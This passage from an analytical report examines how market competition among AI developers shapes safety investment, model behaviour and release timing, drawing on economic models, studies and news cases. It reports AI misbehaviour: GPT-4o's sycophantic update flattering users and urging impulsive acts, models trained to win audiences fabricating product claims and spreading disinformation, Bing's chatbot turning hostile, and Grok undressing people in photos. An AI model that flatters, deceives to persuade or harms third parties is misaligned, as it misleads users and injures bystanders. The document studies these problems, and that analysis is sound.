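to the buyer. Here *v* is the basic value of having an assistant, *s* is how safe the product is, *θ* (theta) is what the buyer gains from each unit of safety, and *p* is the price. The last term is the annoyance of using an assistant with the wrong manner, and *t* measures how much buyers mind. If *t* is 0, nobody cares about manner and everyone buys whichever product offers more safety for the money. If *t* is large, most people buy from the nearer company even when the other is safer, so *t* is the measure of differentiation.

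Each buyer chooses one company. Company A's share of the market is

1/2 + (*θ*(*s*_A − *s*_B) − (*p*_A − *p*_B)) / 2*t*.

The two companies split the market equally if they are equally safe and charge the same price. If A adds one unit of safety, it gains a further *θ*/(2*t*) of the market. When *θ* is 6, that is 30 per cent of all buyers if *t* is 10, but only 15 per cent if *t* is 20.

A safety level of *s* costs a developer *ks*²/2, however many users it has, because it pays for safety training only once. The marginal cost of safety is *ks*, so each further unit costs more than the one before. In the example, *k* is 1.

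### How the company earns its money

Suppose both assistants are free and advertisers pay a fixed sum, *m*, for each user. An extra unit of safety then brings in *m* × *θ*/2*t*. Each company adds safety until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when

*s* = *mθ* / 2*tk*.

If *m* is 10, both companies choose 3 units of safety when *t* is 10 and 1.5 units when *t* is 20. Doubling the differentiation halves the safety, because the same safety improvement attracts half as many users and each user is still worth 10.

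The result changes if the companies choose their prices at the same time as their safety. (For simplicity, serving a user costs nothing.) A company with half the market that raises its price by 1 gains 1/2 from the customers who stay and loses *p*/2*t* from those who leave. These balance when *p* = *t*, so the price rises in step with differentiation. An extra unit of safety now brings in *t* × *θ*/2*t*, or *θ*/2. The *t* has cancelled out, and both companies choose

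*s* = *θ* / 2*k*,

which is 3 whether *t* is 10 or 20. Half as many customers respond to an improvement, but each pays twice as much.

A developer may instead have to settle a model's safety in training, months before it sets the final price. Its rival can then see the improvement and respond with a discount. If A's product is one unit safer than B's, buyers value the advantage at 6, but A ends up charging 2 more than before and B charges 2 less. The price gap swallows 4 of the 6, which leaves an advantage of only 2 to attract buyers. Each company foresees this and chooses

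*s* = *θ* / 3*k*,

or 2 units. Differentiation again makes no difference.

| | Safety, *t* = 10 | Safety, *t* = 20 | Profit, *t* = 10 | Profit, *t* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free product, fixed sum per user | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Price and safety chosen together | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Safety chosen before price | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Differentiation raises profits in every row but never raises safety. This is a problem for the argument that comfortable margins lead companies to spend more on safety. Those margins let companies spend more, but in this example they give a company no more reason to spend the money on safety than on anything else, and less if its product is free.

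ChatGPT's free version, which carries ads, is closest to the first row. Paid access is harder to classify. In the long run companies set prices with their rivals in mind, but the closed models that Demirer and colleagues tracked rarely changed price. While prices stay put, each paying customer also brings in a roughly fixed sum, so the first row may be the better guide.

### Safety that buyers overlook

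Now suppose each unit of safety also prevents 4 units of harm per user to third parties. Each unit is then worth 10 per user to society, 6 to the user and 4 to others. Prices don't affect this total because they only move money from buyers to companies. If both companies supply the same level of safety, an extra unit costs 2*ks* in total, so the best level for society is 10/2 = 5.

Without the third parties it would be 3, which is the level companies supply when they choose price and safety together. In that case, competition gives buyers exactly the safety they would want to pay for and protects everyone else only as a side effect.

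Buyers may not notice all of their own benefit from safety either. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If buyers perceive only half of the benefit, they behave as though *θ* were 3, which halves every safety figure in the table. Companies that choose price and safety together would then supply 1.5 units, less than a third of what society wants.

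Making the products more alike would close little of this gap. It has no effect unless revenue per user is fixed, and even then the companies would start losing money before the gap closed. They break even at about 3.2 units. To reach 5 units, *t* would have to fall to 6, and each company would then earn 5 and spend 12.5 on safety.

If a safeguard protects only outsiders, *θ* is 0 and neither company supplies it in any of the three cases. Many external safeguards also reduce sales, because they refuse some legitimate requests or require the developer to keep customers' data. Differentiation helps a little here. Suppose a safeguard annoys each buyer as much as a price rise of 1. If one company adopts it alone and its product is free, it loses 5 per cent of the market when *t* is 10, but 2.5 per cent when *t* is 20. The safeguard still loses money, but a company that wants it for other reasons,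 such as its directors' convictions or fear of a lawsuit, loses half as much of the market by adopting it.

In the example, everyone buys exactly one assistant, whereas many businesses pay for two. Nobody in it starts or stops using AI because of its safety. If safety brought in people who had been avoiding AI, a company with a distinctive product would have a stronger reason to invest. The two companies are also identical, already have finished products, and don't have to choose between spending on safety and spending on capability. The example therefore doesn't include the kind of race studied in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where the value of winning and the hazard each firm imposes on others both affect how fast firms go.

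### Competition among the developer's customers

Many people use an AI model through a business that has built it into a product. Tsoy, who gives the example of travel agencies with chatbots, models how competition among such businesses affects safety. In his model, one supplier trains the AI, decides how much safety training to give it, and then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses add their own safety training and then compete for consumers.

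Accidents such as bad advice cost a business money through lost reputation or fines. More training makes them rarer, but each additional training example helps less than the one before. If a business adds training of its own, the total amount of safety training behind its product is

(*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

Here *b* measures how costly accidents are, *λ* (lambda) is the price of a training example, and *β* (beta) measures how quickly examples reduce accidents. Competition enters through *A*, the profit a business gains when its cost per sale falls slightly.

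A business with lower costs can sell more, and it takes some of those sales from its competitors. The business counts these sales as a gain, but its competitors' losses offset them across the industry. Businesses therefore invest more in safety than they would if they together chose the amount that maximised their joint profit.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five businesses, assuming that doubling the training halves the cost of accidents. A higher γ means their goods are more alike. The last two columns show what the businesses choose, scaled so that each value at γ = 0.1 is 100.

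| γ | Rivals' combined loss when one business gains $1 from safety | Safety training chosen | Safety training that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 cents | 100 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 57 cents | 83 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 77 cents | 81 | 39 |

The more alike the goods are, the further businesses' safety training exceeds the level that would maximise their joint profit. At γ = 0.9, it is about twice that level. With five businesses, it also exceeds what would be best for businesses and consumers together once γ passes about 0.6. But that calculation leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers beyond what the businesses pay for, so it doesn't show that the products are too safe.

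The absolute amount of safety training, by contrast, falls over most of the range as products become more alike, because competition reduces profits and a firm that sells less saves less by making each sale safer. Once γ passes about 0.82, the amount rises again, but only by about 1 per cent. On these assumptions, firms with distinct products invest about a quarter more in safety than firms with very similar ones.

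This seems to contradict the free-product case on Hotelling's line, where differentiation reduced safety. But advertisers in that case paid the same amount per user however alike the products were, while Tsoy's businesses earn less on each sale when their goods are similar. They also sell less, because in his equations a second, similar product adds little to total demand. Each business sells less than half as much at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.1. Some of the fall in safety training therefore comes from a shrinking market, which needn't happen just because two chatbots have become harder to tell apart.

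### Why the supplier may do too little

The supplier's safety training benefits every business that uses its AI model, so doing the training once can cost less than having each business repeat it. But the supplier may not receive enough of the benefit to make the training worthwhile. In Tsoy's main model, the supplier suffers no reputational damage or liability from accidents and gains from safety only by charging higher fees.

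Suppose a round of safety training would cost the supplier $300,000 and save each of five businesses $100,000. Together, the businesses would save $500,000, so they would be willing to pay for it. But each business negotiates separately, after the supplier has decided how much training to do. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the supplier gets half of each business's saving, or $250,000 in total. That is less than the training costs, so the supplier doesn't do it. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

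If the businesses would do some safety training of their own anyway, they make up exactly what the supplier leaves out. The finished products are just as safe, though the industry spends more than it needed to. The products are less safe only where the best plan would have had the supplier train the model past the point where the businesses would stop adding safety training of their own.

In that situation, the supplier may do too much training or too little. A business that can take many sales from its rivals will pay a lot for a safer model, which pushes up the fee, so in this respect competition between similar products strengthens the supplier's incentive. If five businesses pay a flat fee and the supplier has half the bargaining power, it does less training than would maximise industry profit when γ is 0.1, but more when γ is 0.9.

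Tsoy's model has one supplier, so it may not fit frontier developers, which compete with each other. Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding suppliers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided that businesses find it costly to switch. But in the simplest version of that extension, businesses are matched with suppliers at random. A supplier can't win customers by being safer, so this version leaves out the effect found on Hotelling's line.

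In his analysis, open-weight models get less safety training because a business that downloads one has to pay for that training itself, and no supplier does extra work in the hope of earning higher fees.

All of this applies to fairly small accidents that cost the business money. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and his reasoning wouldn't extend easily to them. A travel agency pays for training because bad advice would send its customers to a competitor. Few customers would leave because the same underlying model had helped someone elsewhere with a cyberattack.

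### How a strict standard helps a newcomer

Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) assume that it does, and ask how this affects a new company's chances against an established one. In their model, the established company's safety standard makes it easier for the new company to catch up, whereas the usual worry about AI markets is that established companies have too much data for anyone to catch up with them.

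The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard than the newcomer to protect its reputation. AI rules often apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is more likely to have its mistakes discovered. Each company uses just enough of its training data to make the model safe enough, and uses the rest to make it useful.

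Suppose each training example has either the most useful answer or the safest one, and a model trained on a mixture gives answers in between. If the established company has unlimited data and uses a share *x* of it for safety, its answers fall short of the most useful ones by an amount proportional to *x*². More data can't reduce this shortfall, because it comes from the mix of answers the company trains on. A newcomer with no safety standard to meet trains only on the most useful answers, so its shortfall comes entirely from limited data and shrinks as it collects more. The newcomer can therefore overtake the established company in usefulness with a finite amount of data.

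The effect can be large. Suppose a stricter standard makes the established company raise the safety share of its training from 10 to 20 per cent, which quadruples its shortfall. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a rate of learning from research on language models, under which the newcomer's shortfall is proportional to 1/*N*^0.34, where *N* is its number of training examples. At that rate, the newcomer can match the established company with about 1/59 of the data it needed before.

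If the established company's data are limited, the newcomer's advantage from its laxer standard depends on how much data the established company has. When the established company has little, the newcomer needs about as much and gains no advantage, because both models are so short of data that an example labelled for safety is nearly as instructive as any other. In a middle range, if the established company's data increase tenfold, the newcomer needs only five to six times as much data as before. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs no more data, however much the established company adds.

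The newcomer's advantage shrinks if it has to meet a safety standard of its own. The journal version, *Safety versus performance* (2025), considers an established company with unlimited data and a newcomer whose standard is only slightly laxer, so the best performance each can reach is nearly the same. Halving the gap between those limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by 15 or more once the gap is small. If the standards are identical, no finite amount of data is enough.

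Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny of dominant companies encourages competition but also lets newcomers gain by being less safe. They write that this "leads to a race to the bottom for safety". Their model shows only part of such a race. Users move to a less safe product, but the established company never relaxes its own standard in response, because the model fixes that standard from the start.

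### The position of a company known for safety

A company that has built its brand on safety may be held to a stricter standard than its size alone would explain. Journalists and customers will judge it by its own promises and call it hypocritical for lapses they would overlook at another company. By the reasoning of Jagadeesan and colleagues, the brand then makes the company easier to overtake, because it has to sacrifice more of its product's usefulness to protect its reputation.

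Anthropic's data-retention rule put it in a similar position, although the competitor that offered customers zero retention was OpenAI, another large developer. The rule also made the product less convenient without making the model less capable. A smaller competitor might gain even more from an established company's rule, because it would attract less attention for not having one itself. If it can also distill the established company's model by training on its answers, it may not need to collect much data of its own.

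However, three of the model's assumptions make the company known for safety look more vulnerable than it may be. Users don't care about safety once a product meets the minimum, so a company's reputation for safety can only lose it customers. Companies don't compete on price. And users all want the same things, so no group of users has a reason to stay loyal to the company. On Hotelling's line, buyers near the established company's end would stay with it even if the newcomer's product were somewhat more useful. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that users with different needs could give companies a reason to specialise, but think this might make entry even easier, since a newcomer could start with a single group of users.

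They also leave open whether the newcomer survives. If it succeeds, it gains the users and computing power that attract scrutiny, and its standard should tighten. Its advantage may last only while it stays small, but that could be long enough for attackers to use its model.

An established company can defend itself by lowering its safety standard or by finding ways to be safe that sacrifice less usefulness. In the model, a newcomer needs more data when the safest answer and the most useful answer are closer together. If the two were always the same, a laxer standard would give the newcomer no advantage. A company known for safety therefore has a commercial reason to fund research that reduces the conflict between safety and usefulness, such as training classifiers to block fewer harmless requests. It has less reason to fund safeguards that would make the product less useful however well they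 were designed.

The theory is based on a much simpler statistical model than a chatbot, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether language models trained for both usefulness and safety behave the same way. The theory also fits some kinds of safety better than others. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon always makes a model less useful to the person asking, but a model that invents fewer facts is both safer and more useful, so a newcomer gains nothing by neglecting that kind of safety.

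## What does competing for users do to how models behave?

A model that invents fewer facts is more useful, but people don't always like its answers better. Companies that compete for users train their models partly on what people like, so the training can favour a pleasing answer over a more useful one.

### How approval enters training

A developer can ask users to rate single answers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or show them two answers and ask which is better. It uses many such judgements to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people will like an answer. In post-training, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly.

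Developers often turn to usage data later, when they give a new version to some users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare how the two groups respond (an A/B test). If people with the new version rate it higher or come back more often, the developer has a reason to release it to everyone. These adjustments are frequent. Willison (2025) notes that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had received five major updates by May 2025.

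Ratings measure how an answer feels when someone reads it. A person who asks whether to quit their job can rate the encouragement today but won't know for months whether it was good advice. Their spouse, who also has to live with the decision, can't rate the answer at all.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

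OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such ratings are often useful, but that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the developer takes a weighted average, the honest answer scores higher only while the ratings carry less than a third of the weight. Above a third, the developer rewards the flattering answer without intending to.

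*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* includes a comment from Ryan Lowe, formerly at OpenAI, who thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, it had asked testers to check tone and style but had not told them to look for flattery. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because A/B test results were good. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that OpenAI also said it had not been focusing on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier.

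OpenAI did not blame competition for any of this. But the A/B tests measured what a company needs to win users, and OpenAI gave them more weight than the doubts of people whose job was to find faults. It corrected the mistake within days after users complained, which suggests that market pressure can work against flattery when it is obvious. Milder flattery might have passed the same tests without anyone complaining.

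### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested. Some had come to think of the older model as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

The restored model did not include the April update, so the protesters were not asking for that degree of flattery back. Many preferred GPT-4o's manner. But OpenAI learned from the protest that a more capable model could lose customers if it seemed colder, and that a small group of strongly attached users could change a product decision.

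OpenAI had already conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a personality helps those who want a blunt assistant, but it also lets the people most susceptible to flattery choose a flattering one. Warning labels have done little to reduce how much flattery influences people's decisions.

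### Companions and adult content

xAI has competed more openly for people's affections. In July 2025 it added companions to Grok, animated characters that users can talk to and flirt with. Grok also has a "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions than ChatGPT, according to Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

Grok's looser restrictions harmed people who weren't using it. X users got it to "undress" people in photographs, most of them women, and some of the images showed people who appeared to be minors. Some regions banned Grok, and xAI changed the product under threat of legal action.

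OpenAI planned to relax its rules for adults. In October 2025, Altman announced that verified adults could generate erotica in ChatGPT from December. In December, he reportedly declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on the core product (Shrivastava, *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*). The company then aimed to release the feature in the first quarter of 2026 and introduced software that estimates whether a user is a minor.

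In March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode again. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users", including intelligence and personality. Later that month OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely. In early September adult mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

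The reason OpenAI gave for shelving the erotica feature was its shift towards business products, not safety. Business customers, such as a bank choosing an assistant for its staff, have no use for erotica. Thubron adds that investors were worried about the feature and that OpenAI already faced lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides. The feature had been attractive as a way to compete for consumers, but it became a distraction partly because OpenAI was now competing for businesses. OpenAI could revive the plan if consumers became the priority again.

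Adult mode would also depend on keeping teenagers out. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers and said it would try to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Seven weeks later the non-profit Common Sense Media found that the teen version's safeguards were not working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Parents would have struggled to discover this by comparing advertised features.

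### Training models to win

These cases involve many influences at once. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, isolated one of them by training models to win over an audience and checking whether they became less honest. (Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They were told to stick to the facts. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, then commented on both and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 items per task and tested them on another 1,024.

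One method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate both the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that produced it. The other, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, which can show why a message worked.

El and Zou measured success by how often the audience preferred a trained model's message to the untrained model's. The "6.3% increase in sales" in their abstract means the trained model won 56.3 per cent of these contests, where 50 per cent is a tie. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

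| Task and problem | Model and method | Contests won | Messages with the problem, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 26.69% → 30.01% | +12.5% |
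| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0 per cent.

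Even that increase amounts to about 3 more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the whole difference came from the first check. In the second and third, it flagged the trained and untrained models equally often, at 2.54 per cent.

The social media result is more solid. The 7.5 per cent gain in engagement and the 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation come from the same model and training method, and all three checks gave similar figures. The percentage rise in disinformation is large because Qwen rarely spread it before training. About 17 of 1,024 posts contained disinformation beforehand, and about 49, or 5 per cent, did afterwards. One of them raised the death toll in a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. An increase of three such posts in every hundred would matter on a platform with millions of posts a day.

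Llama, by contrast, won more readers on the same task while spreading less disinformation. Overall, the problems became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and problem. But when El and Zou described the simulated people with age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies, only misrepresentation and populism rose clearly on average. Disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

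The simulated audience was at least a fair guide to what people find persuasive. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated figure. But they couldn't check the claims. In one case the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the original product description never mentioned. A real buyer might notice such an error after delivery, and El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's feedback could discourage some fabrication.

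The experiment is also better evidence about businesses that use AI to sell than about the companies that develop it. A frontier developer trains much larger models and rewards honesty as well as popularity. It can also restrict what customers do with its models. OpenAI's systems blocked El and Zou from training a model on election content, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

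The way the incentive works carries over. If one seller trains its model this way, it wins more customers. If its competitor does the same, the two return to equal market shares, but the extra false claims remain.

### When rivals' biases cancel out

Competition can also make advice more honest. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned model even if every available model is misaligned, as long as they are misaligned in sufficiently different ways.

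One example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. One company's gain in prescriptions is another's loss, so if all the relevant companies take part, these competing interests cancel out on average, leaving only their shared interest in the patient's recovery.

The companies' biases can cancel out if the user's utility function lies in the convex hull of the companies' utility functions, meaning that it is a weighted average of them with no negative weights. A utility function lists how much the user or a company values each action the user might take in each situation.

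Another of their examples has a judge and two advisers, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and both advisers know the truth. The judge gets a payoff of 2 for the right verdict and 1 for the wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if the defendant is convicted and nothing if the defendant is acquitted, and for the defence lawyer it is the reverse. The two advisers' payoffs therefore add up to the judge's.

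| What the judge goes by | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, so always convicts | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Defence lawyer's slanted account | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| The truth | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

In the slanted account, the defence lawyer calls all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent, which is just honest enough for the judge to acquit. Suppose the judge compares the advisers and follows the more useful one. If the judge is following the prosecutor, who reveals nothing, the defence lawyer can win the judge over by telling the truth, and gains 0.67. If the judge is following the slanted account, the prosecutor gains by telling the truth. Once either adviser tells the truth, the other can't offer the judge anything more useful.

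This works only if the advisers respond to each other. If each prepares as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence lawyer gives the slanted account, and a judge who listens to both still gets only 1.67.

In general, the companies' biases needn't cancel exactly. The condition is that some non-negative weights *w* and a constant *c* satisfy

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

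for every action and situation, where the *U*s are the companies' utilities and *u* is the user's. If the user picks the best single model after evaluating them all, then in any equilibrium (a situation in which no company gains by changing only its own model) the user loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned model. The reasoning is the same as in court. If the user were doing worse than that, at least one company would gain by offering the model that a perfectly aligned company would have offered.

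### How well the condition fits

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of models come closer to people's values than single models do. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated those judgements as the user's values. They then reworded the instructions to create 100 imperfect versions of the model. The best weighted average of their judgements had an error about 52 per cent lower than the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real people, the error was about 71 per cent lower. A simple average did much worse than the best weighted one.

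They found a similar pattern with nine language models and Americans' answers to opinion surveys. In separate simulations, each of up to six competing advisers was a column of numbers in a small table, not a language model. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and adding a second adviser usually brought a large improvement.

The reworded versions may make the theory look stronger than it is, because their errors scatter around the values they were meant to capture. Collina and colleagues prove that if companies' errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough number of companies will satisfy the condition. Their formula gives a conservative estimate of 415 companies for ten possible actions, ten situations, ε at 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. A well-chosen weighted average might need far fewer, but only a few frontier developers exist, and they train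 their models in similar ways.

The theory also assumes that users know how each model behaves and draw the right conclusions from its output. But El and Zou's audience saw only the finished message. A shopper who knew how often a seller's model made up what a product was made of would trust the claim about silicone less, and the seller would gain less from making it.

### Many users and personalised models

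People want different things, so a model that suits one person may not suit another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and compares companies that can tailor a model to each user with companies that must give everyone the same one.

When companies personalise their models, the guarantee holds for each user separately, under two conditions. Each company's interests must divide into a part for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a non-negative combination of the companies' parts for that user. Every user then does nearly as well as they would with an aligned model that had only the information all the companies share. Adding users with unusual interests doesn't undermine the guarantee for existing users.

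When every user gets the same model, the guarantee can fail under the same condition. In one of their examples, a user gets 1 for guessing correctly between two equally likely outcomes and 2/3 for playing safe. The company shares this user's interests, so it reveals the answer. If there is also a second user whom the company would much rather see play safe, it has to tell both users the same thing. It then reveals the answer to neither, and the first user's payoff drops from 1 to 2/3.

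A single model can still serve everyone under a stricter condition, roughly that each company wants only some mixture of what its users want. In survey data with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, errors were about 30 to 40 per cent larger under the stricter condition than under the weaker one. Even the weaker condition fitted some groups less well than others, and very conservative Americans were the hardest political group to match. These are average errors, but the theorems depend on the worst case.

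### When everyone wants more engagement

Companies' biases cancel out only if they point in different directions. Suppose someone is talking to a chatbot at two in the morning about a worry. Going to bed is worth 1 to them, and talking for another hour is worth 0.5. If every company cares about the user but also gains 0.8 from the extra hour, each values bed at 1 and talking at 1.3. Any weighted average of the companies' interests then favours talking, however many such companies there are.

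Differentiation in how companies earn money could benefit users. A company that shows advertisements gains from a longer conversation, while one that charges a flat monthly fee pays for every extra answer. If the hour costs the second company 0.4, giving it twice the weight of the first makes the biases cancel. However, a subscription company may also want people to become attached enough to renew.

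In the theory, companies profit from what users do regardless of who advised them, as a drug company profits from a prescription even if a competitor's AI recommended it. A chatbot company profits mainly from people who use its own product, which gives it another reason to treat users well, provided they can recognize good treatment. The A/B tests of April 2025 suggest that many can't, at least at first. If people choose the assistant that flatters them, competition will push companies to make their assistants more flattering.

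### When people use one model

The guarantee can still hold when a user relies on one model. In one version of the theorem, the user chooses a single provider after comparing what all of them offer. Many businesses already pay for two providers and can make that comparison. But many consumers rely mainly on one assistant, and a company gains nothing by offering better advice to people who never try its assistant.

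Personalisation may make it harder for users to compare assistants. An assistant that remembers two years of conversations with a user will probably give better answers than a rival with no such history, even if the rival would serve them better in the long run. This problem doesn't arise in the theory, which assumes that users can observe the available personalised models before they choose.

### When someone else is harmed

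Competition for users guarantees nothing to people who aren't users. The people who asked Grok for undressed images of women got what they wanted, but the women in the photographs were not choosing between providers. Better competition would have served those users better, but it would have helped the women only where users cared about the people they might hurt.

An attacker is also a user, but the theory's guarantee does not cover him if every company loses, because of lawsuits or its directors' principles, when an attack succeeds. In that case, no weighted average of the companies' interests matches his. This shared bias protects the public. Diversity among companies removes the protection if even one company's interests match the attacker's, because the guarantee then covers him.

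## How have rivals' launches affected release decisions?

Protecting people who don't use a model may mean delaying its release while rivals sell theirs. Since 2022, AI companies have rushed some models out and held others back, and OpenAI has done both within a year.

It is hard to prove that a rival caused any of these decisions. A model takes months to build, and the leading companies release new ones so often that two launches in the same week may be a coincidence. Better evidence would be a message to staff that mentions the rival, a change to the launch date after the rival's release, or a manager's decision to overrule people asking for more time.

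### Google and Microsoft answer ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google proposed a "green lane" to speed up ethical reviews of AI products and said it would reconsider how much risk to accept. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft announced one for its search engine, Bing, the next day.

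Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google's head of AI governance had overruled members of her team who thought Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. She said she had passed an analysis of the risks to senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch. Ten days after announcing its Bing chatbot, Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns because the chatbot had become hostile in longer ones.

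Competition almost certainly changed Google's release schedule. The company had already built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from most of the public until a rival's success made caution a competitive disadvantage.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests, reported that competitive pressure had led the company to cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI had given testers six months before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

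METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published its own account of testing o3 when the model came out on 16 April. It had tested o3 "in a relatively short time", using only simple software to help the model act as an agent, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Short tests are therefore likely to make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

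OpenAI had also changed its plans for o3. In February Altman had said that the company would build it into GPT-5 rather than sell it separately. On 4 April, ten days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, he announced that o3 would come out within weeks. He said that GPT-5 was harder to put together than expected and could be made much better with more time. Those reasons may fully explain the change, but without a separate o3 release, the delay to GPT-5 would have left OpenAI for months without a new reasoning model to compete with Google's.

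### Safety reports that came late

Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and had already tested the model for safety. She said that Google was releasing models more often to keep up with the industry.

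Doshi thus linked the pace of releases, but not the missing document, to competition. Google may have done all the tests it thought necessary, but for about three weeks outsiders using the model had to trust that it had.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, and published a model card on 20 August. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that outsiders could not tell what testing xAI had done. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. By the time the card appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5. xAI had an obvious reason to launch before then, but little besides the timing suggests that it skipped the card to do so. A company that gives safety reports a low priority might publish them late even without a rival.

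### OpenAI's code red

The evidence is better for December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and on 1 December Altman sent staff his "code red" message. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward in response to Google. OpenAI released it on 11 December. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives overrode some employees who had asked for a delay to improve the model.

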